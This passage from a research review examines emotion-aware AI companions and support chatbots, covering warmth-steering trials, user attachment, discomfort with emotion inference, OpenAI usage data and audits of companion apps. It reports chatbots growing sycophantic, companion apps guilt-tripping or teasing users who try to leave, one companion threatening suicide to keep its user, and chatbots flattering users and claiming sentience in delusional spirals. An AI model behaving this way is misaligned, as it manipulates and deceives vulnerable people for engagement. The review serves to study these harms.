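Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1, possibly because a model that constantly expresses feelings and claims to have had human experiences strikes people as false. A company that adjusts its chatbot to maximise ratings could accidentally choose the setting that creates the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and put the typical 2025 model at a dose of about 0.28, though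 newer models may differ.

At higher doses, the steered model became more sycophantic as well as warmer. In tests, its sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but its warm versions probably agreed with people more and were friendlier, and either could have made people feel understood.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them an unpaid chance to say goodbye to the AI. About 44% did, and they reported much more separation distress than those who did not. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models, but some people said goodbye to the coldest version, and 16% of them felt worse about it afterwards. Overall, the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly between warm and cold models. A goodbye can be ordinary politeness, but the odds of one were about twice as high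 after a month as after a single conversation.

Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern found in some addictions. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group. The figure was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model to people who discussed policy with a cold one. The researchers call this pattern a signal of "dependency formation". That seems too strong, because they sorted people only by whether their liking and their sadness had gone up or down. Someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would count.

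The month of conversations did little for well-being. Warm models made people feel slightly better right after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over time. At the end, users of warm and cold models did not differ in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The interval for that difference, −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, rules out all but tiny average effects. Social health did not differ significantly either.

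People who had discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed policy. They did about as well as people who had only one conversation, while the policy group did slightly better than both. Talking about feelings may therefore have taken up time that could have been better spent, rather than causing harm. The study tested a general-purpose model with a general sample of adults, so its result doesn't contradict the Therabot trial, in which people with diagnoses used a system designed for therapy.

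### Style and access, rather than emotion modelling

None of these trials isolates the effect of modelling a user's emotional state. The Therabot and Kai trials varied whether people had access to an agent, and the MIT and OpenAI trial varied voice and topic. The steering vector changed how warmly the model behaved, but a model can behave warmly without estimating how the user feels.

The memory condition in the steering-vector study comes closest. After each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a summary that included the user's emotions, facts, preferences and earlier advice. Half the participants had a model that could consult these summaries. Participants rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with the summaries and 33 without them. Yet memory had almost no effect on attachment or well-being, although it made the AI seem a little more like a friend.

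This is mild evidence that a stored emotional record is not what makes people attached. But the summaries mixed emotions with other information, and the model without summaries could still respond to feelings within a conversation. The study also found that warmth can make an agent seem to know people better than it does. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm version rated its memory of them 13 points higher than those with a cold one. The person who writes to the support app every night may likewise feel known by it because it is warm.

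Some of the bond may come from the user's expectations. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants at first saw the new chatbot differently from their companion, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. How they saw their companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot. People who already have a companion may therefore transfer much of that relationship to the next chatbot they use. The study didn't include people without companions, so it can't show how a first bond forms.

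### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. In psychology, attachment means turning to particular others for safety when distressed, drawing confidence from them, and protesting when separated from them. The psychologist Fan Yang argues in Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* that generative AI offers "a sense of security" and so resembles what people base secure relationships on. Someone who opens an app at 1:40 a.m. because nothing else calms them seems to fit part of the definition of attachment.

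A 2026 review of 12 studies found that people form meaningful bonds with AI agents, but it found no proof of true attachment or behavioural addiction. One reason for caution is that questionnaires written for human relationships can give high scores to weaker feelings. Someone who agrees with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished" could be attached to the AI, but people might also feel sad when a television series ends.

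The term "addiction" has a similar problem. Hwang and colleagues list three of its usual signs: salience, when an activity dominates a person's thinking and behaviour; tolerance, when they need more of it to get the same effect; and withdrawal, when stopping makes them feel bad. The steering-vector study provides limited evidence of withdrawal and little of salience or tolerance. It also found that the strongest dose put people off, whereas in most addictions a larger dose leads to more dependence. Kirk and colleagues think "displacement" may be a better description, meaning that conversations crowd out sleep or friends without necessarily doing direct harm.

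Averages may also hide a vulnerable minority. *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) reports on research linking problematic use to attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being abandoned. The link was stronger in people who had formed an emotional bond with the AI and saw it as human-like. This is a correlation, but it identifies a group that a trial of the general public could easily miss.

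A company can ask whether a user's bond with an agent is harmful without first deciding whether it is a true attachment. People can be deeply attached to an agent and still have a full life, or be unable to stop using one they feel little for.

### Telling helpful reliance from dependence

Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice. Two people who use a support app in different ways might give the same answers. For example, both might write to it every night and be sad to lose it, but one uses it to plan what to say to a sister and then phones her, while the other has stopped phoning theirs.

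A trial could distinguish them by recording people's contact with others and with professionals before they start using the app and for months afterwards. Counting calls and appointments would be better than asking people how sociable they feel. Even then, if people used less therapy, an independent clinician would have to assess whether they had recovered or had given up treatment they still needed. The same question applies to the prediction in the Kai trial's ISRCTN registration that improvement through Kai will reduce people's perceived need for traditional therapy.

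Researchers also need to see whether people can cut down when they want to. The steering-vector study couldn't show this because it fixed the number of sessions and paid people to attend. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people could use the chatbot as much as they liked, so the heavy users were self-selected. To find out what heavy use does, researchers could randomly assign people to unlimited access or a limit of 20 minutes a day, then compare the whole groups, including people who never reached the limit. They could also ask everyone at the start how much they wanted to use the app, then check later who had tried and failed to keep to that amount.

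Researchers could gather further evidence by pausing the app after three months for a random half of its users, for two weeks, with a human on call. Feeling worse during the pause wouldn't prove dependence, since losing anything helpful can make people feel worse. Researchers would learn more by tracking whether users applied what they had learned, turned to someone else, or spent the two weeks looking for another chatbot. The Therabot trial stopped the prompts in its second month but left the app available, so it didn't test how people manage without it.

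To find out whether emotion modelling contributes to dependence, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the agent's warmth, memory and availability the same. They could leave crisis detection on for everyone and let only half the agents use the emotional-state estimate in ordinary conversation. This would be safer than swapping estimates between users, as one could in an experiment on refunds, because an agent with the wrong estimate might miss someone's despair. If users whose agents had the estimate recovered faster and kept in touch with family and friends as often as before, the estimate would be helping them. If they only wrote to the app more, that would be a reason to turn the estimate off.

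## How people feel about having their emotions inferred

People can feel uneasy about an agent inferring their emotions even when it helps them. The trials of support agents measured symptoms, loneliness and attachment, but barely examined whether people minded the inference. Most of the evidence on this comes from surveys, interviews and small studies in which researchers showed people what an AI system had inferred about them.

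### Showing users the chatbot's picture of them

Picard wanted computers that detect people's emotions to show them which emotions were being detected. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested a similar idea with demographics instead of emotions. Their dashboard, beside a chat window, displayed the chatbot's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence level.

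To read these guesses, the researchers trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2, using thousands of invented conversations with users whose characteristics were known. The system added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", after the user's last message and applied the probe to the activations at the end of that sentence.

Users could also change what the system inferred about them. To allow this, the researchers trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's message. When a user set their gender to male, for example, the system used the matching probe's weights as a steering vector in ten layers until the reply was complete. These changes could have unexpected effects. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it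 claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, the chatbot's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Five participants said seeing the guesses was "uncomfortable", and six said it could be uncomfortable at times, particularly when a guess was wrong. But participants strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.00). One said that if the chatbot was going to have a picture of them anyway, they would rather see and adjust it.

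Some of the discomfort was a reaction to what the dashboard revealed. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said she was sad that the better setting didn't match who she was. Hiding the dashboard would have spared her that feeling, but she would still have received the worse answers.

Only 19 people took part, most of them students or researchers, so the true share of similar people who would feel uncomfortable could be anywhere from about a tenth to a half. Emotions would be harder to display than demographics, because people know their own age and can correct it with confidence but may not be sure whether they are anxious. Seeing the word on a screen could also make them more anxious. In a negotiation, the customer with the torn sofa could use the controls to set "anxious" to zero and perhaps get the offer meant for a calm customer.

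### What people's own chats reveal about them

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States a wider range of conclusions drawn from their own chat histories. A language model extracted facts from each person's messages, then inferred things the person had not stated. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the writer feels pressure to keep working while ill.

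Each participant rated up to 12 inferences, which made 215 in all. They picked half of them because they stood out, and the software added those it judged most sensitive from the rest. Average comfort was 3.97 on a five-point scale, where 5 was the most comfortable. But 14 of the 18 people gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 2 or lower. Comfort depended heavily on whether an inference seemed intrusive and whether it came as a surprise:

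| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The researchers call the last group the "creepy corner". The effect of surprise is more informative than the effect of intrusiveness, because people can be expected to be uncomfortable with inferences they find intrusive. One participant didn't dispute an inference that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't expected the system to work it out from her earlier conversations. If surprise is part of the problem, people might mind an estimate of their emotional state less when the agent has told them in advance what it looks for. The study didn't test this, and the comparison is based on only 35 intrusive inferences.

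Better accuracy wouldn't remove the discomfort. Participants rated 22 inferences as inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 as accurate but uncomfortable. Those 15 tended to concern emotionally sensitive topics, details of identity that could expose someone to discrimination, or confidential work.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside software used it to act on the person's behalf. One participant worried that advertisers who knew what someone struggled with could exploit it. Another found visible recommendations less intrusive than a chatbot changing how it talks to you, as an agent does when it adjusts its tone to a user's mood.

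The average of 3.97 is weak evidence of how people would feel in a negotiation. Participants saw the inferences in a study, where they could keep any of them private from the researchers and nobody was using them to set a price. Only some of the inferences were about feelings. All the inferences came from the researchers' own software, so they may differ from what a commercial chatbot infers.

### Workers and patients

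People are much less accepting of emotion recognition at work. *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults who had just read about ways the technology might benefit employees. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves. Others hoped for better support or less biased managers, but they also feared discrimination and losing their jobs. Some expected to fake the right emotions for the system, or to quit.

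Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 workers for *Emotion AI at Work*, six of whom knew that their employers had used emotion AI on them. The workers saw the practice as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers introduced the term "emotional privacy" for what the workers wanted to protect, and found that workers may display the feelings an employer expects to hide their real ones.

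Masking of this kind would tire people and make the estimates less accurate. On a support app it could be dangerous, because if someone hides their despair, the agent may never ask about suicide. Being watched may also be a burden in itself. A survey participant with several health conditions, quoted in an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, said that awareness of being analysed "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

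Patients see more potential benefits in having their emotions inferred. In *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare*, some respondents thought the technology could improve diagnosis, help people talk about their condition, or identify someone at risk of self-harm. They also feared wrong diagnoses, misuse of the results, and having less say in their own treatment. In related interviews with 13 American social media users, most disliked the idea of software that detects distress and intervenes, partly because they doubted it could offer authentic care. A minority were reluctantly more positive because it might help other people.

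Privacy rules don't seem to be enough to settle these worries. Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, asked people to judge 56 scenarios combining 14 purposes with two settings and two kinds of data. All the scenarios assumed consent and confidentiality, yet the judgments were generally unfavourable. In the workplace, people were more positive about promoting safety or supporting the mental health of a whole group than about making medical diagnoses. In healthcare, they judged all but one of the purposes more negatively, even though most of them served patients' care.

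The manuscript is unclear about whether people mind an agent that reads only their messages less than one that watches their face. It reports that people judged inferences from speech and text more negatively, but then interprets the result as a judgment against facial recognition.

The workplace paper, the healthcare paper and the scenario study all draw on the same survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate surveys. Most respondents were also imagining the technology rather than describing their use of it. An employer has power that an online shop lacks, because a worker who objects may have to give up a salary, while a customer can usually close the chat.

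Average attitudes hide differences between groups. Roemmich and Andalibi found that people from marginalised groups had stronger privacy concerns than the general population, but were more positive about purposes that could improve support or access to care. Another article from the University of Michigan School of Information reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable with emotion recognition than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. Developers can't assume that people at higher risk of misuse will all object to the technology, or to the same uses of it.

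### Unease at machines that seem to understand

People may also find the ability itself unsettling, whoever is using it. In Stein and Ohler (2017), *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, 92 people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched two characters talk. Digital Trends reported that everyone saw the same scene, but the researchers gave each person one of four accounts of it. People felt more aversion when they believed the characters were computers aware of emotions. Stein and Ohler link this to a threat to human distinctiveness, because people regard empathy and social understanding as especially human.

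However, reading emotions may be one of the less disturbing things a machine can do. In two online experiments with 335 and 536 people, Grundke found that people considered mind-reading robots eerie but felt less aversion to robots that read emotions. Grundke notes that people are used to others reading their emotions. The customer with the torn sofa might therefore accept an agent that notices worry, but be disturbed to learn that it had also worked out the lowest refund they would take.

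It isn't clear how far reactions to robots and virtual characters apply to a text chat. In National Geographic's *The uncanny valley, explained*, the researcher MacDorman distinguishes the automatic, visceral reaction to an almost-human figure from unease about a chatbot, which involves thought. Another researcher in the article considers them the same. If MacDorman is right, explaining what the agent does with its estimate of people's emotions could change how they feel about it, for better or worse.

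### When people learn that the sympathy came from a machine

The best-known case of discomfort with simulated empathy involves Koko, an online peer-support service. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Users had rated these messages more highly than those written by people alone, and response times had halved. But Morris said the approach stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped, because simulated empathy "feels weird, empty".

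The announcement caused an outcry over whether users had consented. Morris later told Insider that users had known about the bot, and that the "people" in the announcement were Morris and the Koko team. If so, the episode shows that the staff became uncomfortable but doesn't show how users felt.

Controlled experiments provide better evidence. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) independently varied who wrote a reply and how it was labelled. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI-written. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, where AI wrote all the replies but some were labelled as human. People rated those as more empathetic, especially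 when they emphasised shared feeling and care.

The label saying who wrote the replies can't have changed how well they fitted what people had written. People seem to value the belief that somebody has spent time on them and cares, and a more accurate estimate of their emotional state can't give them that. But the experiments tested the effect of telling people who wrote the message, and someone who already knows they are talking to an AI has no such belief to lose.

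What the agent displays about itself can still matter to those users. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. Before it replied, some saw five seconds of "thinking" about empathy and support, others saw "thinking" about expertise, and a third group saw none. All the replies came from the same prompt.

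| Visible "thinking" | Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | Understanding and trust (0–100) | Warmth (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About support | 49.1 | 65.4 | 4.7 |
| About expertise | 39.2 | 71.6 | 4.2 |
| None | 35.2 | 61.7 | 4.0 |

The five-second pause may explain part of the difference between the last row and the others, since some participants took it as a sign of effort. But both kinds of "thinking" had the same pause, so the 10-point gap between them in emotional responsiveness must come mainly from the words.

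Those words came from a separate prompt that asked the model to state the chatbot's values and intentions, so they were not a record of how the chatbot produced its advice. In one example, after the user wrote that they were overwhelmed, the chatbot said it aimed to validate their "feelings of being overwhelmed". A company could use the same method to make an agent seem more caring and call it transparency. It wouldn't work on everyone, because some participants found the supportive version "fake" or "patronizing". Neither version made people significantly more eager to talk to the chatbot again.

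### When the agent misses the feeling

An agent that made no attempt to recognise emotions would avoid some of these reactions and cause others. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people who had experience of mental health problems and had been psychologically harmed by using a conversational agent. It used their accounts to list 19 harmful behaviours and 21 kinds of harm.

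Participants frequently reported emotional insensitivity, where the agent failed to recognise how someone felt or to respond appropriately. One person asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the agent refused to help without properly explaining why or acknowledging the problem. The listed behaviours also include too much emotion and relentless positivity, so a uniformly warm tone wouldn't solve the problem. The harms include "perceived intrusion", and one participant described a sense of being constantly watched.

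An agent can also cause harm by using information it has about someone's mental health. When another participant mentioned hearing noises at home, the agent suggested a link with their past schizophrenia, and the participant began to distrust their own senses.

The survey included only people who had had a bad experience, so it can't show how common these experiences are or whether insensitivity does more damage than intrusion. It does show that failing to respond to someone's feelings can also cause harm. In later workshops, seven people with lived experience recommended that agents acknowledge distress and ask questions before assuming what a person wants. Asking also gives the person a chance to correct the agent's first impression.

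### What comfort reveals about harm

People don't feel uneasy about an estimate of their emotions if they don't know it exists, so a company that judged its agent by users' comfort would have a reason to hide the estimates. Suppose a shop's agent labels the emotions of 1,000 customers and gets 200 of them wrong. If it shows the labels, 250 customers feel uneasy, but the 200 can correct the mistake. If it hides them, those 200 receive offers based on a feeling they don't have, but nobody complains, so the agent would get better ratings in a survey after the chat.

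Even when an agent correctly estimates a user's emotions, the user's comfort is a poor guide to whether the agent is causing harm. In the experiment on advice with a hidden aim, few people seemed to notice the manipulation, and most called the agent helpful. Conversely, a direct question about suicide may be both the least comfortable and the most useful moment of a conversation.

People can also only judge what they know about. The customer might be glad that the agent noticed the worry about rent, then object on learning that this led to the €150 offer with a ten-minute deadline. The second reaction is the better guide because it reflects what the agent did with the estimate. Researchers studying whether people accept emotion inference should therefore describe the agent's objective and who will use the estimate before asking for a rating. Monteiro and colleagues did part of this by naming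 who would use each inference.

Discomfort is stronger evidence of harm when it changes what people do. A worker who spends the day pretending to be cheerful is worse off even if the employer never looks at the data, and so is a patient who stops confiding in the only service available at night. The interviews and surveys suggest that people would react in these ways, but they mostly record what people expect to do. Researchers could run a trial in which they tell some users about the estimate, let others see and correct it, and compare how much each group discloses afterwards.

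How an agent discloses its estimate probably matters as much as whether it does. At 1:40 a.m., a label reading "despair, 87%" could feel like a verdict. The agent could instead say that the user sounds as if they have given up, and ask whether that is right. The shop's agent could tell customers before bargaining starts that it estimates their moods, explain how it uses the estimates, and let them turn this off. A support app could offer the same choice, but it should explain separately what happens to crisis detection, because someone who doesn't want an app commenting on their mood may still want it to notice when they are in danger.

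## Product logs, audits, surveys of use and case reports

Most participants in the studies of discomfort imagined an agent that infers feelings, but many people already talk to a chatbot about their own feelings. Records of everyday use can include people too distressed for researchers to include in an experiment. But nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot, and the company that runs it usually decides which records outsiders see.

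### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates of use depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite recent surveys in which 4% of American adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Stanford's policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* reports that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults used them for "mental health purposes". Someone who asks a chatbot how to sleep better might count as using it for "mental health purposes" but not for companionship or emotional support or advice.

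The figure is higher still in surveys of only people who use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had sought emotional support, coping advice or similar help from it, according to *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). If half of all adults used generative AI, that would be about a sixth of adults.

Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Distressed people have more reason to look for support, and some may turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist, so this correlation doesn't show that chatbots cause distress.

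Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions to find out what attracts people to chatbots for emotional support. They list constant availability, anonymity, the absence of judgement and not having to burden anyone, but caution that people who post on Reddit may not be typical of other users. The wider public is more sceptical. Yam (2026) reports in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that more Americans believe chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental-health support than believe they help. Many who hold that opinion may never have used a chatbot this way.

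### What OpenAI found in its own records

A company can look directly at what people write. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations alongside the trial with the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI used a language model to answer up to 25 questions about each conversation, without any employee reading them. The model started with five broad questions, such as whether the user seemed lonely or possibly dependent on ChatGPT. If the answer to one of these was yes, it then answered related questions, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name.

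OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) focuses on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, the researchers added the 1,000 heaviest users of advanced voice mode to a group they followed, and they compared this group with randomly chosen voice users. Their closer analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. Most of these users rarely or never showed signs of emotional engagement in most of the categories studied, so the paper calls such engagement rare. In the top tenth of users for each category, however, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

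An average over all users would therefore hide the people of most concern. Over the following weeks, a small group showed more emotional signs and others showed fewer, but the analysis can't show whether ChatGPT was responsible. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* acknowledges that either the model's behaviour or events in people's lives could explain the changes.

OpenAI also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. People who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotion in their conversations, which is some evidence that the automated labels are meaningful. But that comparison could include only about 400 people, all of whom had chosen to answer. The survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had first come out on phones, so it probably missed many of the people the researchers most wanted to reach.

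"Rare" also depends on what the researchers count. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document that became public only because an employee leaked it to *The New York Times*. Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that the company's researchers also warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions. A calm question about a sister's wedding would count as seeking life advice but might show no sign of loneliness or dependence. The 15% figure and the one described as "rare" are also about two years apart.

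In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious problems in a given week. The figures below combine those reported by Gizmodo and in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, with numbers of people based on about 800 million weekly users:

| Sign | Share of users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
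| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

When a sign is this rare, even a very accurate detector can distort the total. If it wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, those errors would make up two thirds of a reported rate of 0.15%. The detector would also miss people who hint at suicide without mentioning it. Outsiders can't tell which error is larger without access to the conversations.

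A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people appear week after week, which matters most for dependence. A weekly count of 1.2 million people strongly attached to ChatGPT could include many who get over it quickly, or it could be the same 1.2 million all year, in which case far fewer people would be affected, but much more seriously. OpenAI could check this from its own records. The figures don't show whether talking to ChatGPT made anyone more or less likely to attempt suicide, because they include no similar people who didn't use it.

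### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Outsiders can sometimes test a product without the company's help. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested the moment when a user wants to leave but a company that earns money from longer sessions would prefer them to stay. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half in very long conversations.

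Researchers audited six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user. It exchanged four casual messages with the companion and then sent a scripted goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each of 200 replies per app put emotional pressure on the user. The share that did was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

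The paper's main figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. Both averages count every app equally, however many people use it, so neither shows how likely a typical user is to get such a reply. The paper's summary also refers to "1,200 real farewells", although a language model wrote the user's side of each conversation.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the companion would be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint. To test whether these tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built for the study. Each person then had to say goodbye, and the chatbot responded with one of six fixed replies, chosen at random. After that they could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

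In a later experiment, the researchers recruited 1,186 people and analysed the answers of 1,137. These people didn't talk to a chatbot. They imagined using a companion app, read a goodbye and one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, among other things. The results of the two experiments were:

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat (seconds) | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
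|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people in the chat longer, though never by much more than a minute on average. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement is based on the number of messages, which was close to zero after a neutral reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger also led people to send more messages in response to the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they wanted to leave.

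The participants may have been less determined to leave than real users, because the researchers decided when they had to say goodbye. On the other hand, they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond. None of these experiments measured what happens when a user gets such a reply every night for months.

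The teasing "one more thing" remark kept people longest and was resented least. People were no more likely to want to quit the app after it than after a neutral reply, and no more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to detect manipulation would probably remove the message about grabbing the user's arm and keep the teasing remark.

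This is good evidence that some companion apps put emotional pressure on people, but it doesn't show that they estimate anyone's emotional state. An app only has to recognise a goodbye to reply "You're leaving already?" The simulated users had been making small talk, and in the experiments everyone in a group got the same reply however they felt. Researchers could test for emotion modelling by sending identical goodbyes after cheerful, anxious and despairing conversations. If the app put more pressure on the despairing users, it would be responding to more than the goodbye.

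The audit also can't show whether companies intended this behaviour, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. A developer may have written instructions to keep people talking, or training on engagement may have produced the same result. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may have been possessive because that was their role. The cause makes little difference to a user who wants to stop talking, but a regulator or developer would need to know it to prevent the behaviour.

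### Romantic companions that ask for reassurance

Interviews suggest that the pressure extends beyond goodbyes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers didn't have to rely only on what participants remembered.

One participant told an AI companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to reassure it. Another companion repeatedly asked its user whether she really loved it. A third threatened suicide when its user wanted to end the relationship, which frightened her so much that she was reluctant to try another companion. Another user had based that character on a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat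 may have come from the role rather than the company's design.

In the first example, the companion seems to have detected that its user was tired, but it then turned the conversation to itself by asking for reassurance. This is closer to exploiting an emotional state than the replies in the farewell audit, because the user had just described how he felt. But one exchange can't show whether his tiredness prompted the request or the companion would have asked for reassurance whatever he had written.

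Chen and Hiniker describe these behaviours as designs that serve the product to the user's detriment. Their evidence of harm to users is stronger than their evidence of motive, since they had no access to the companies' instructions or training. They recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and contacted some people who had already posted about their companions. People with dramatic stories are more likely to post and to accept an invitation, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is. Several participants were also using general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are not sold as romantic partners.

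### Overreliance in donated conversations

Nguyen and colleagues looked for overreliance in 114 chat histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They excluded histories that consisted only of role-play. Three to five people read each history and marked any of 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether a feeling was justified. They separately marked signs of harm visibly linked to the AI.

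At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but harm appeared in only 10.5%. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because some of the behaviours are mild. Treating the AI as a genuine companion appeared in the most histories; for example, one user asked it for a story about its life as a spy. Sharing details of one's private life occurred most often. Statements that there was no need to talk to other people occurred five times, and compulsive return to the AI once.

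As in OpenAI's records, a few people accounted for most of the behaviour. Five histories contained 60.7% of the messages the readers marked. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that companies respond to patterns that recur and build up, rather than to single messages. That seems sensible, since a system that reacted to every private detail would interrupt many harmless conversations.

The donated histories are a poor guide to dependence over time. Only 63 people's files had usable dates, and half of those covered about two and a half hours or less. The readers also knew only what people mentioned in the chat, so they couldn't always tell whether someone who wrote every night had stopped calling friends or had a busy social life. The method also built in some overlap between overreliance and harm, because it counted "dependency" on the AI as a harm and "emotional dependence" as one of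 the 14 behaviours.

The donated chats include a clear case of an agent failing to recognize a user's feelings. A user told Replika that their spouse had been unfaithful, and it responded by asking for the user's name. The user angrily told it to pretend to be human for once. A companion that estimated emotional state more accurately would have served this user better at that moment, but it might also have given them more reason to rely on it.

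### The chat logs of 19 people who reported harm

The most detailed evidence about severe cases comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 391,562 messages, supplied by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or by their families. Many of these people came through a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models.

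The researchers defined 28 features, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and a language model checked every message for these features. It agreed with the majority of human readers on 78% of a sample of 560 decisions. Two researchers read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and rejected 12 of the 81 marked suicidal and 51 of the 133 marked violent. Publishing only the automatic counts would have overstated the number of violent messages by more than half.

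Moore and colleagues report in their results section that chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70% of their messages, though their introduction gives more than 80%. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may encourage excessive use. But people already attached to a chatbot are likely both to write romantically and to keep writing, so the link doesn't show that romantic messages make conversations longer.

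What the chatbots did after one of the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm is especially relevant to emotion modelling:

| Response within the next few messages | Share of cases |
|---|---|
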